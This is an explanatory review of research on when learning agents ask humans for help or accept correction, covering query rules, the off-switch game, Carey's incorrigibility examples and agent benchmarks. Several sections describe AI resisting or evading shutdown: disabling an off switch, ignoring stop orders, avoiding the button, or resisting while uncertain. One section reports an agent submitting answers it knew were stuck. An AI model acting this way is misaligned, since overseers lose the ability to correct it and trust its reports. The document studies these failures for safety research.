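C may be in the class but start with too little weight to be in the leading set. Suppose its weight is 0.001, A and B share the rest equally, and α is 0.01. The learner then takes 50 steps on average to make its first query. If the expert answers b, the weight of C rises to about 0.024, because A and B gave that answer a low probability. C then enters the leading set, and the learner starts asking almost all the time. With α = 0.0001, C would have been in the set from the start.

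If C is outside the class, the expert's answers can only move weight between A and B. Each answer of b multiplies A's weight relative to B's by 5/3, because A assigns b a probability of 0.05 and B assigns it 0.03. Starting from equal weights, nine such answers push B below 1% and out of the leading set. The query probability is then zero, because only A is left and its two probabilities add up to 1. After about 450 steps and nine answers that contradicted both models, the learner permanently stops asking and continues to take action a 95% of the time.

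Under either model, nine b's in a row have a probability of at most 0.05⁹, or about two in a trillion. The answers are overwhelming evidence that the class is wrong, but the weights only compare models with each other, so they can't reveal an error that all the models share. Ensembles have the same limitation. A designer could add a check on how improbable the expert's answers are under the best remaining model, and two b's would already look suspicious. But the check needs answers, so it has to catch the problem before the learner stops asking.

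### What the theorems promise

Cohen and colleagues prove that queries become rare and that the learner nevertheless behaves much like the expert. Let w be the prior weight of the true expert policy, |A| the number of actions and θₜ the query probability at step t. The first result is

E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

where the sum runs over all future steps. The right side is finite, so the query probability has to approach zero. The total number of queries may still be infinite, as long as they become rarer.

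A second theorem shows that the true policy stays in the leading set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w. If w is 0.001, then α = 0.00001 gives a probability of at least 99%. With α = 0.01, as in the example above where the learner overlooked C, the bound is negative and so provides no guarantee.

The most important result for safety is that events that would be very unlikely if the expert acted the whole time are also unlikely when the learner acts, as long as the true policy stays in the leading set. This holds only in what Cohen and colleagues call a fair setting, where the environment and the expert respond to an action in the same way whether the expert or the learner chose it. An expert who drives more cautiously after seeing the learner make a mistake would violate this condition.

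All of these results assume realizability, since w is zero if the true policy isn't in the class. They also need α to be well below w, which nobody knows in advance. Lowering α to be safe makes the bounds extremely loose. With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, the right side of the first inequality is about 5 × 10¹⁹, which would allow a query at every step for about 300 billion years at five decisions a second. The bound on unlikely events contains the same constant. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on w a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible.

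In practice the rule can do far better than its bounds. In a test on a toy problem, a travel agency employee recommended restaurants to three clients by choosing four yes-or-no features at random, with probabilities that suited each client. The learner considered about half a million possible sets of probabilities, one of which was the employee's. A client quit if the recommendations became clearly distinguishable from the right ones. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. Clients needed recommendations on only three steps out of eight, so the learner asked for about 4% of the recommendations. The test satisfied realizability, the rule's main assumption, by construction, so it shows how the rule performs when that assumption is true.

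A prior weight that is too low can do permanent harm even if the true policy is in the class. The models may depend on the whole history, so the class can include experts who change their minds. Suppose an owner tells a robot where to put a cup once per episode. Half of the prior weight goes to "always on the left", a quarter to "on the right from episode 1", an eighth to "on the right from episode 2", and so on. With α = 0.001, the learner asks in each of the first nine episodes because a change in that episode still has enough weight to be in the leading set. From the tenth episode on, a change has too little weight, and all the leading models predict "left". If the owner switches then, the learner never finds out. A prior that falls more slowly would keep the learner asking for longer, but the weights have to sum to 1, so changes that come late enough always fall below the threshold.

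### The pessimistic agent and its mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had used a similar idea a year earlier for an agent that seeks reward. The agent assigns weights to models of the world, which predict observations and rewards, and separately to models of a mentor. It selects world-models from most to least probable until they hold a share β of the total weight, for example 95%. It then follows the policy whose worst expected reward across those models is highest.

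To decide whether to hand over, the agent draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random according to their weights and calculates the reward the mentor would get under them. The mentor acts if this exceeds the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if that estimate is zero, which means every option looks as bad as possible. If the true world and the true mentor are both in the model classes, the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability of asking goes to zero.

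The safety result covers events that have never happened before, including ones that the designers couldn't describe. The proof uses an imaginary world that matches the real one until some event E occurs and then gives zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, no observation can favour the real world over this one. If the imaginary world has enough weight to be among the models that the agent considers, any plan that triggers E has a worst case of zero. The agent picks another plan or hands over. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E is at most

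(1 − β)/w_E

where w_E is the prior weight of the imaginary world. For w_E = 10⁻⁶, keeping this below 1% takes β = 0.99999999. The imaginary world has to be in the class, which Cohen and Hutter ensure by including every world-model up to a certain computational complexity.

They also give a reason to let the agent decide when to ask. A mentor may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never take it. This is a fair objection to relying only on human gating, since the pessimistic agent doesn't need anyone to recognise the danger.

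The agent isn't an imitator, however. In one of their examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, while heads gives twice as much reward as tails. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, no matter how high β is. This increases its reward, but it also means greater pessimism doesn't make the agent indistinguishable from its mentor.

### Asking when a state is unfamiliar

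Calculating exact weights over a large class of models is usually infeasible. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid it by assuming that what is safe in one state is nearly as safe in a similar one. Let μ(x, y) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe after taking action y in state x, and let m(x) be the mentor's action there. They assume that

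|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

for some constant L and any two states x and x′. If L = 1 and the nearest recorded state is at a distance of 0.01, then copying the mentor's action from that state adds at most one percentage point to the risk. They call this local generalization.

The assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in the worst case, a learner whose rate of asking falls to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would never cause one. Their construction represents each state as a number between 0 and 1 and divides that interval into many small sections, each with its own correct action. Knowing the correct action in one section doesn't help the learner find the correct action in the next.

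With a million steps, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and 1,000 questions, the learner gets no answer for at least 9,000 sections and can only guess there. Because of local generalization, a wrong guess lowers the probability of getting through a step by only about 0.000025 on average. But about 450,000 wrong guesses reduce the probability of getting through all the steps to about one in 77,000.

Their positive result adds the condition that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. ("Simple enough" means a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension if the states aren't too concentrated in one place. Both measure how many arbitrary patterns of answers the class can fit.) The algorithm asks for two separate reasons:

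- At random, with a fixed probability. The answers shift weight towards policies in the class that match the mentor, which limits how often the learner is wrong.
- Whenever the nearest recorded state in which the mentor took the action that the learner is about to take is too far away. This limits the cost of each error.

As the number of steps T grows, the learner's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which it asks a question both approach zero. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' learner, this learner has built-in audit queries.

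*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to learners that must also earn reward in environments where some mistakes are permanent. In its motivating example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and no learner can know which to choose without help. With a mentor and the assumptions above, the learner's average reward per step approaches what the mentor would earn from the same starting point, and the rate of asking for help falls to zero, as in the earlier result.

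The guarantees require a great many random questions if it takes many numbers to describe a state. These are the random query rates that the two papers' settings give for a run of a million steps:

| Numbers describing a state | 2024 algorithm | 2025 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 12 | 76% | 59% |

The simulated cup-placing robot in Zhao and colleagues' experiments took twelve numbers as input. With the 2025 settings, its random query rate would fall to 1% only for runs of about 10⁵² steps. These settings protect against the worst case. Real states often vary in fewer ways than the number of inputs suggests, so a designer might get by with far fewer questions, though the theorems would then no longer guarantee the result.

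Plaut and colleagues need realizability to keep the number of wrong predictions low, whereas it serves a different purpose in Cohen and colleagues' proofs. With realizability, the number of mistakes grows at most logarithmically with T for a learner that gets feedback at every step. Without it, the usual bound grows with √T, which Plaut and colleagues say is too weak for their result on reward. But the distance rule limits the harm of each error even if the mentor's policy is outside the class, because the learner takes an action only if the mentor has taken the same action in a nearby state.

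That protection depends on how distance is measured. If changing the colour of a traffic light barely changes the distance, the distance rule won't make the car at the green light ask either. Hidden context and expert shift also break the guarantees, because the guarantees assume that the mentor follows one fixed policy based on the same state the learner observes.

Plaut and colleagues defend the assumption with a medical example. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray will usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, they argue, the two spots aren't really similar, and a better description of the situation would place them far apart. The learner can do without that description as long as it can find out how far the current state is from the nearest recorded one, which they consider easier, though "far from trivial".

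The argument shows that a suitable measure of distance can exist, but a gate has to use one that somebody has built or trained. An experiment that Plaut co-authored suggests how such a measure could fail. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let agents ask for help in CoinRun, a platform game in which agents are known to learn the wrong goal during training. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but agents that used their internal state to decide when to ask didn't ask until they had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that the internal state didn't represent the coin at all, so a measure of distance based on it would be unlikely to detect a coin in an unusual place.

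### Whether a class can be broad enough

Defenders of realizability can answer that the class may be as broad as one likes. Cohen and colleagues suggest including every computer program that outputs a policy, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of program length. The class then includes any expert whose behaviour some program can reproduce. Cohen and Hutter make the same point about models of the world, and say that a class this large makes the assumption "innocuous".

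Searching a broad policy class need not take many more labels. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023) cites a bound on expert queries that grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, so squaring that number roughly doubles the bound. The true policy may start with a tiny weight, but demonstrations can raise it quickly. If each new demonstration rules out models that hold half of the remaining weight, the true policy's weight doubles each time. If the true policy is a 1,000-bit program, it starts with a weight of about 10⁻³⁰¹, and a thousand such demonstrations would make it a leading candidate.

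This is a good answer to the claim that no class could contain a human expert, but it doesn't help much with a learner that has to run in practice. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is tractable only when the class of models is very simple. Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is often infeasible, because a computational model of an expert will always differ somewhat from the expert. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* calls the assumption unreasonable when people supply the answers and the class consists of neural networks. It also proves a lower bound for problems in which the expert's policy is outside the class but some policy inside it would achieve the same reward.

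In practice, robots use approximations such as a five-member ensemble, which leaves out nearly all of the class. For the car at the green light, a full Bayesian calculation would have both the speed rule and the light rule in its leading set, unless the light rule started with far too little weight. The two rules predict opposite actions, so the lowest probability that any rule in the set gives each action is close to zero, and the learner almost certainly asks. If all five networks in an ensemble rely on speed, the learner almost never asks.

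The Bayesian calculation drops a model when the expert's answers are evidence against it, whereas the ensemble lacks the light rule because training never produced it, even though that rule fits the expert better. The theorems don't cover that kind of omission. De Haan and colleagues' subset policies come closer to what the theory requires, but they too can consider only the inputs the designer has listed.

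Cohen and colleagues hope that an approximate match to the expert will be enough. They consider it plausible, but do not prove, that if the best approximation to the expert in the class rarely causes some bad event, the learner will rarely cause it too. Even if true, this helps only when the class contains a good approximation. In the example with actions a and b, the closer of the two available models takes a on 95% of steps, while the expert takes it on 2%.

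## Deferring to correction when the agent judges the need for it

People can intervene without waiting for a takeover request. Someone who sees a robot arm carrying a cup to the wrong place can press a stop button, whatever the arm's gate has computed. An agent that is confident in its error won't ask for help, but it may still accept an intervention, depending on its design. If the button cuts power to the motors, the arm stops regardless of the agent's confidence. The arm may keep moving if the stop command instead goes to the program that made the mistake, and that program weighs the command against everything else it has learned.

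Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention" despite incentives to resist, a definition that *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes. One proposal is to make the agent unsure what people want, which gives it a reason to let people stop it.

### What waiting is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models deference to human correction using a robot that is considering a single action. The human knows the action's value to them, U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U. The robot can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce the action and wait, leaving the human free to switch it off.

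A rational human lets the action go ahead only if U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. The robot's best choice alone is worth max(E[U], 0). Therefore

gain from waiting = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action might be good and might be bad.

The gain from waiting depends on the robot's confidence. For a normal belief with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the first term is μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ), where Φ and φ are the standard normal distribution function and density. With μ = 1 and σ = 2, the robot gives the action a 31% chance of being harmful, and the gain is about 0.40. If σ falls to 0.25, that chance drops to about one in 30,000 and the gain to about 0.000002.

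The original game has no penalty for waiting, although asking takes a person's time. If we add a penalty of 0.01 for asking, the uncertain robot still asks and the confident one doesn't. Suppose the true value U of the confident robot's action is −5. Asking would have prevented that loss, because the human would have stopped the action. The robot acts anyway because it decides based on its belief about U, not on U itself. This can happen with a less confident robot too, since at that penalty asking stops being worthwhile once σ falls below about 0.58, when the robot still sees a 4% chance of harm.

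In the game, asking and leaving the switch alone are a single choice, but a real robot can act without asking and still leave its switch working. It therefore has no reason to disable the switch just because asking is a burden, but it does have one if it expects the human to press the switch by mistake. If she stops one good action in a hundred, leaving the switch working lowers the confident robot's expected payoff by about 0.01 per action, which is thousands of times what it expects to gain from her judgement.

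Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model such mistakes with a human who allows the action with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more errors. If β is 1 and the robot is certain that U = 1, the human allows the action 73% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.73 and acting is worth 1. In their example, a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) uses a different model of human error and also concludes that deferring to an error-prone human is never the best option for a robot without uncertainty.

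A designer could try to make the robot less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a version of the game where the robot receives a noisy reading of what the human wants. Extra uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was steeper when it had more actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the true uncertainty, but a learner that makes confident errors is less uncertain than it should be.

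### Orders from a fallible person

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give the robot a stream of orders instead of an off switch. The robot can obey each order, or it can infer the preferences behind the orders and act on those. They suggest that a self-driving car should yield when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in snow, but not when a child switches on manual mode by accident.

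"Should Robots be Obedient?" measures a robot's "autonomy advantage", which is the expected reward of the robot's own choice minus the expected reward of following the human's order. If the robot's model is correct and the human sometimes errs, the best robot never does worse on average than a blindly obedient one, and it eventually reaches the largest possible advantage. The best robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. This is a serious argument against making robots simply follow orders.

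The result reverses when the robot's model is missing features. In simulations with ten actions described by ten features, such a robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model had irrelevant extra features was more obedient than it needed to be, but it still did better than the blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving the robot a more complex model when in doubt.

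One of their examples shows how a missing feature can make an order impossible to follow. A robot chooses among three actions with the features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it assumes that an action's value is a weighted sum of its two features. Whatever the weights, one of the outer actions is at least as good as the middle one. Suppose the outer actions are reversing and driving forward, the middle one is stopping, and the human orders a stop because of something the features omit, such as a child beside the car. No weights make stopping the single best action, so the robot moves no matter how often she repeats the order.

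Milli and colleagues propose a test that a robot can use to detect whether its model of the human's preferences is wrong. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, ten rounds in their simulation. For each order, it calculates what it would have done if that order were its only evidence about the human's preferences. With their estimation method and a correct model, the calculated action should nearly always match the order. If it often doesn't, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations where the model was missing features, robots with this test did better than robots without it. When nothing was missing, the test made performance only slightly worse.

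The test can fail if the robot's record of the orders is wrong too. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, imagines a human who always picks a good action over a bad one, but the robot's software represents both as the same action. The robot records the human choosing that action every time, so it predicts her perfectly. Once the trial period ends, it performs the bad version every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot can ignore shutdown commands permanently while its own check shows perfect accuracy.

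### A sign error and a stop button

In Carey's main example, the mistake is in the robot's reward formula. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. The risky action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot compute 2 + 52θ instead. It then expects 2 or 54 and takes the risky action whatever the human orders. In half of those cases, or 5% of the total, θ is 1 and the robot loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to its average reward. Earning the maximum of 2 in every other case would contribute only 1.9, so the average would still be negative.

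Letting the human order a shutdown halfway through doesn't help, because shutting down is worth 0 and the faulty robot expects more from continuing. The robot is uncertain about θ and learns about it from the human's orders, as the off-switch game recommends. But none of its hypotheses says that the formula itself is wrong, so this is a failure of realizability. Carey then tries several repairs:

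| Design | What the faulty robot does when θ = 1 | Best expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Treats the stop order as evidence | ignores it | below 0 |
| Always obeys the stop order | stops | 0.9 |
| Always obeys, but can avoid the place where the button works | avoids it | below 0 |
| The same, with a large reward for stopping | stops, but so does a correct robot | 0 |
| The same, with equal reward for stopping and continuing, if avoiding the button costs a little | stops | above 0 |
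| The same, if avoiding the button gains a little | avoids it | below 0 |

The 0.9 comes from first ordering the robot to take the safe action and then ordering it to shut down. A correct robot takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one disobeys, reaches the button and stops with 0. The approach works because the stopping rule doesn't use the reward formula, but it fails in the third row because the formula still controls the robot's route to the button.

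The example is built to make its point, with a 10% chance of a sign error and a loss of 50. It proves that uncertainty about preferences isn't enough for corrigibility, but it doesn't show that errors of this size are common. Carey argues that some misspecification is likely in practice because designers have to use approximations, since exact reasoning over every possible set of preferences is intractable.

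### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about U only from the human's decision. If it had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general objection. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the Arbital article is a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the safety agenda of Stuart Russell's centre at Berkeley.

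Suppose an AI considers three possible utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and believes that people know which is right. It starts to pursue U₁ and sees its programmers approach the shutdown button. It infers that U₁ is wrong, and now gives U₂ and U₃ a probability of one half each. If it compromises between the two, it might score 0.4 on whichever is right. If it shuts down, people will pursue the right one less skilfully than an AI could, and might score 0.7. So it prefers to shut down. (The scores are only for illustration.)

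But the AI can instead avoid shutdown, gather evidence until it knows which function is right, and then pursue that one, for a score of perhaps 0.9. An AI that foresees this has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain. Arbital concludes that a sufficiently advanced AI of this kind will be no more corrigible than one given, from the start, the utility function it would eventually have learned.

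Making the AI believe that it can't learn more doesn't make the scheme work. Deference requires human behaviour to depend on which function is right, so the AI can still learn by watching people. If no observation can resolve the uncertainty, the AI will average over the remaining functions and treat the average as a fixed goal.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach can reply that an AI which has correctly learned what people want no longer needs to defer. Arbital accepts this, and agrees that designers could let the AI learn as fast as possible if they knew how to write a starting distribution that would reliably converge on human values. The disagreement is over whether anyone can write one. Those who expect to make mistakes in the distribution want corrigibility to protect against them, and argue that uncertainty within the faulty distribution can't provide that protection. Astral Codex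 Ten gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. People's answers help it choose the colour but don't change its plan to make paperclips.

One could also reply that resistance won't always pay. Arbital lists cases in which the AI would have little to gain, for instance if its goals are limited to a task, or if its aims differ so little from people's that it would lose more by fighting than it could gain. Corrigibility also need not rest on uncertainty about goals. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes Elliott Thornley's proposal for agents that have incomplete preferences and are neutral between running for a longer and a shorter time. Thornley also has a theorem that an agent which prefers not being shut down will reliably prevent the shutdown button from being pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown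 problem* (2026) points out that the theorem relies on assumptions about rational choice, such as planning by backward induction, which some authors reject.

Present-day robot arms, like Arbital's AI, defer only temporarily, since takeover requests can stop during training while the learner is still wrong. The strategic part of this argument has little to do with them, because a policy cloned from demonstrations doesn't plan to evade its off switch.

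### Stopping an agent that sees no reason to stop

The alternative is to make correction independent of the agent's estimate. Carey recommends a small module that detects shutdown commands and overrides everything else, with code simple enough to verify. The rest of the system should have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module and a slight incentive to keep it, even if the reward formula or the list of available actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one. For a robot that can't plan ways to avoid shutdown, the override matters most. HG-DAgger already provides one in practice, since the human's steering replaces the learner's regardless of how uncertain the ensemble is.

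An override needs someone to use it. If a supervisor takes two seconds to notice a problem and press the button, a learner making five decisions a second will take about ten more actions. The supervisor can also press it when nothing is wrong, in which case the owner loses the advantage that Milli and colleagues attribute to a robot with a good model. Stopping isn't always safe either, for example when a car is in the fast lane or a robot arm is holding a heavy load over someone's foot.

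Fixed limits need no supervisor. For the car stuck at a green light, a timer could call the expert after the car has been stationary for 40 seconds. If the car waits through 30 seconds of red, the call comes 10 seconds after the light turns green. A 20-second limit would cause a false alarm at every such light, while a 40-second limit causes one in every longer traffic jam. Limits on speed, force or spending work the same way. Fixed limits don't catch errors that stay within them, such as putting the cup down gently in the wrong place.

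Designers can also require approval for whole classes of actions, chosen from the record instead of from the agent's confidence. Suppose again that the robot has σ = 0.25, and that a fraction r of its proposed actions are worth −5 and would be stopped by a reliable human. Compulsory approval prevents an average loss of 5r per action but takes up human time valued at 0.01, so it is worthwhile if r exceeds 0.2%, or one action in 500. The robot's own estimate of the gain is 0.000002. Designers can estimate r from audit queries, but they need about 1,500 clean audits to show with 95% confidence that r is below 0.2%.

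### Language-model agents that choose when to ask

Software agents built on large language models now have to choose whether to ask or act in ordinary work. The Decoder reports, based on Anthropic's deployment data, that the coding agent Claude Code pauses to ask questions during complex tasks more often than its users interrupt it. This measures how often the agent asks, so it doesn't show how many necessary questions the agent didn't ask.

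To count confident errors that never trigger a request for help, an evaluator has to know what information is missing. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 database and programming tasks and removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each, 1,131 in all. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" gives no time limit for "quick". Agents could question a simulated human, which supplied missing information only when asked about it. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking.

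| Model | Database tasks passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it didn't ask about | Programming tasks passed with all information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it didn't ask about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 86% | 67% | 2% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 77% | 67% | 1% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 41% | 85% | 5% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 39% | 69% | 9% | 65% |

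A pass means success in at least one of three attempts. The share of gaps the agents didn't ask about is close to a miss rate, since an agent can hardly complete a task without filling every gap. The agents also asked many useless questions, as only 26% to 57% of their questions were about a real gap.

Trinh and colleagues used another language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without noticing that anything was missing, much like a learner whose signal stays low. But in 45% of its failures in one category, Claude acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. A robot gate can't fail this way because it sends requests automatically, whereas a language model has to choose to ask.

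These models date from early 2026, but newer ones still have trouble choosing questions. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an unfinished study from November, tested four models on 43 planning tasks such as routing vehicles or assigning nurses. A simulated operator, modelled on 79 sessions with 19 people, knew facts that were missing from the records. For each fact, a solver calculated whether it could change the best plan. Many facts that could change it were paired with similar-sounding facts that couldn't. For example, one vehicle's early return time might change the best routes while another's made no difference.

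On 58% of tasks, the strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, produced a first plan that couldn't be carried out, and the weakest did so on 98%. When the models were given all the facts in advance, these failure rates ranged from 5% to 28%. The three models that asked regularly learned 39% to 52% of the relevant facts and 32% to 41% of the irrelevant twins, so their questions were only slightly better targeted than indiscriminate ones. On one group of larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked about 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the relevant facts.

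The same study separates asking for correction from accepting it. The operator could reject the agent's first plan without being asked, and the agent could then revise it twice. GLM-5.3 Flash asked fewer than one question per task, yet rejections reduced its average loss from 0.98 to 0.62, on a scale where 1 is a plan that can't be carried out. The other three models started between 0.60 and 0.82 and finished between 0.42 and 0.45. In sessions with real people, who often rejected a plan without giving the reason, the share of unworkable plans from one model fell from 33% to 8%. So an agent that asks badly can still benefit from correction it didn't request. But the people had a checker that compared each plan with the true conditions, which a supervisor watching a robot rarely has. Rejections also helped little on the largest tasks, where three of the four models ended with an average loss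 of about 0.8 or more.

Neither study estimates how often agents fail to ask in everyday use, because the evaluators planted the gaps. These gaps were also easier to notice than many of the confident errors in imitation learning. A careful reader can see that a request leaves "quick" undefined, but a learner cannot tell from a camera image that its expert could hear a horn. If a software agent asks too seldom, a designer can change its instructions or training but has no threshold to lower.

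Training does help. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question, and a final reward for the share of gaps found. The model asked better questions and passed more of the tasks held out from training. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks. However, the reward requires a list of the gaps, so the training has the same limit as a risk predictor trained on recorded failures.

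Timing also limits the comparison. The operator in Tang and colleagues' study rejected plans before anyone carried them out, so a confident error required one revision. A robot that is first corrected after it acts may already have dropped the cup.
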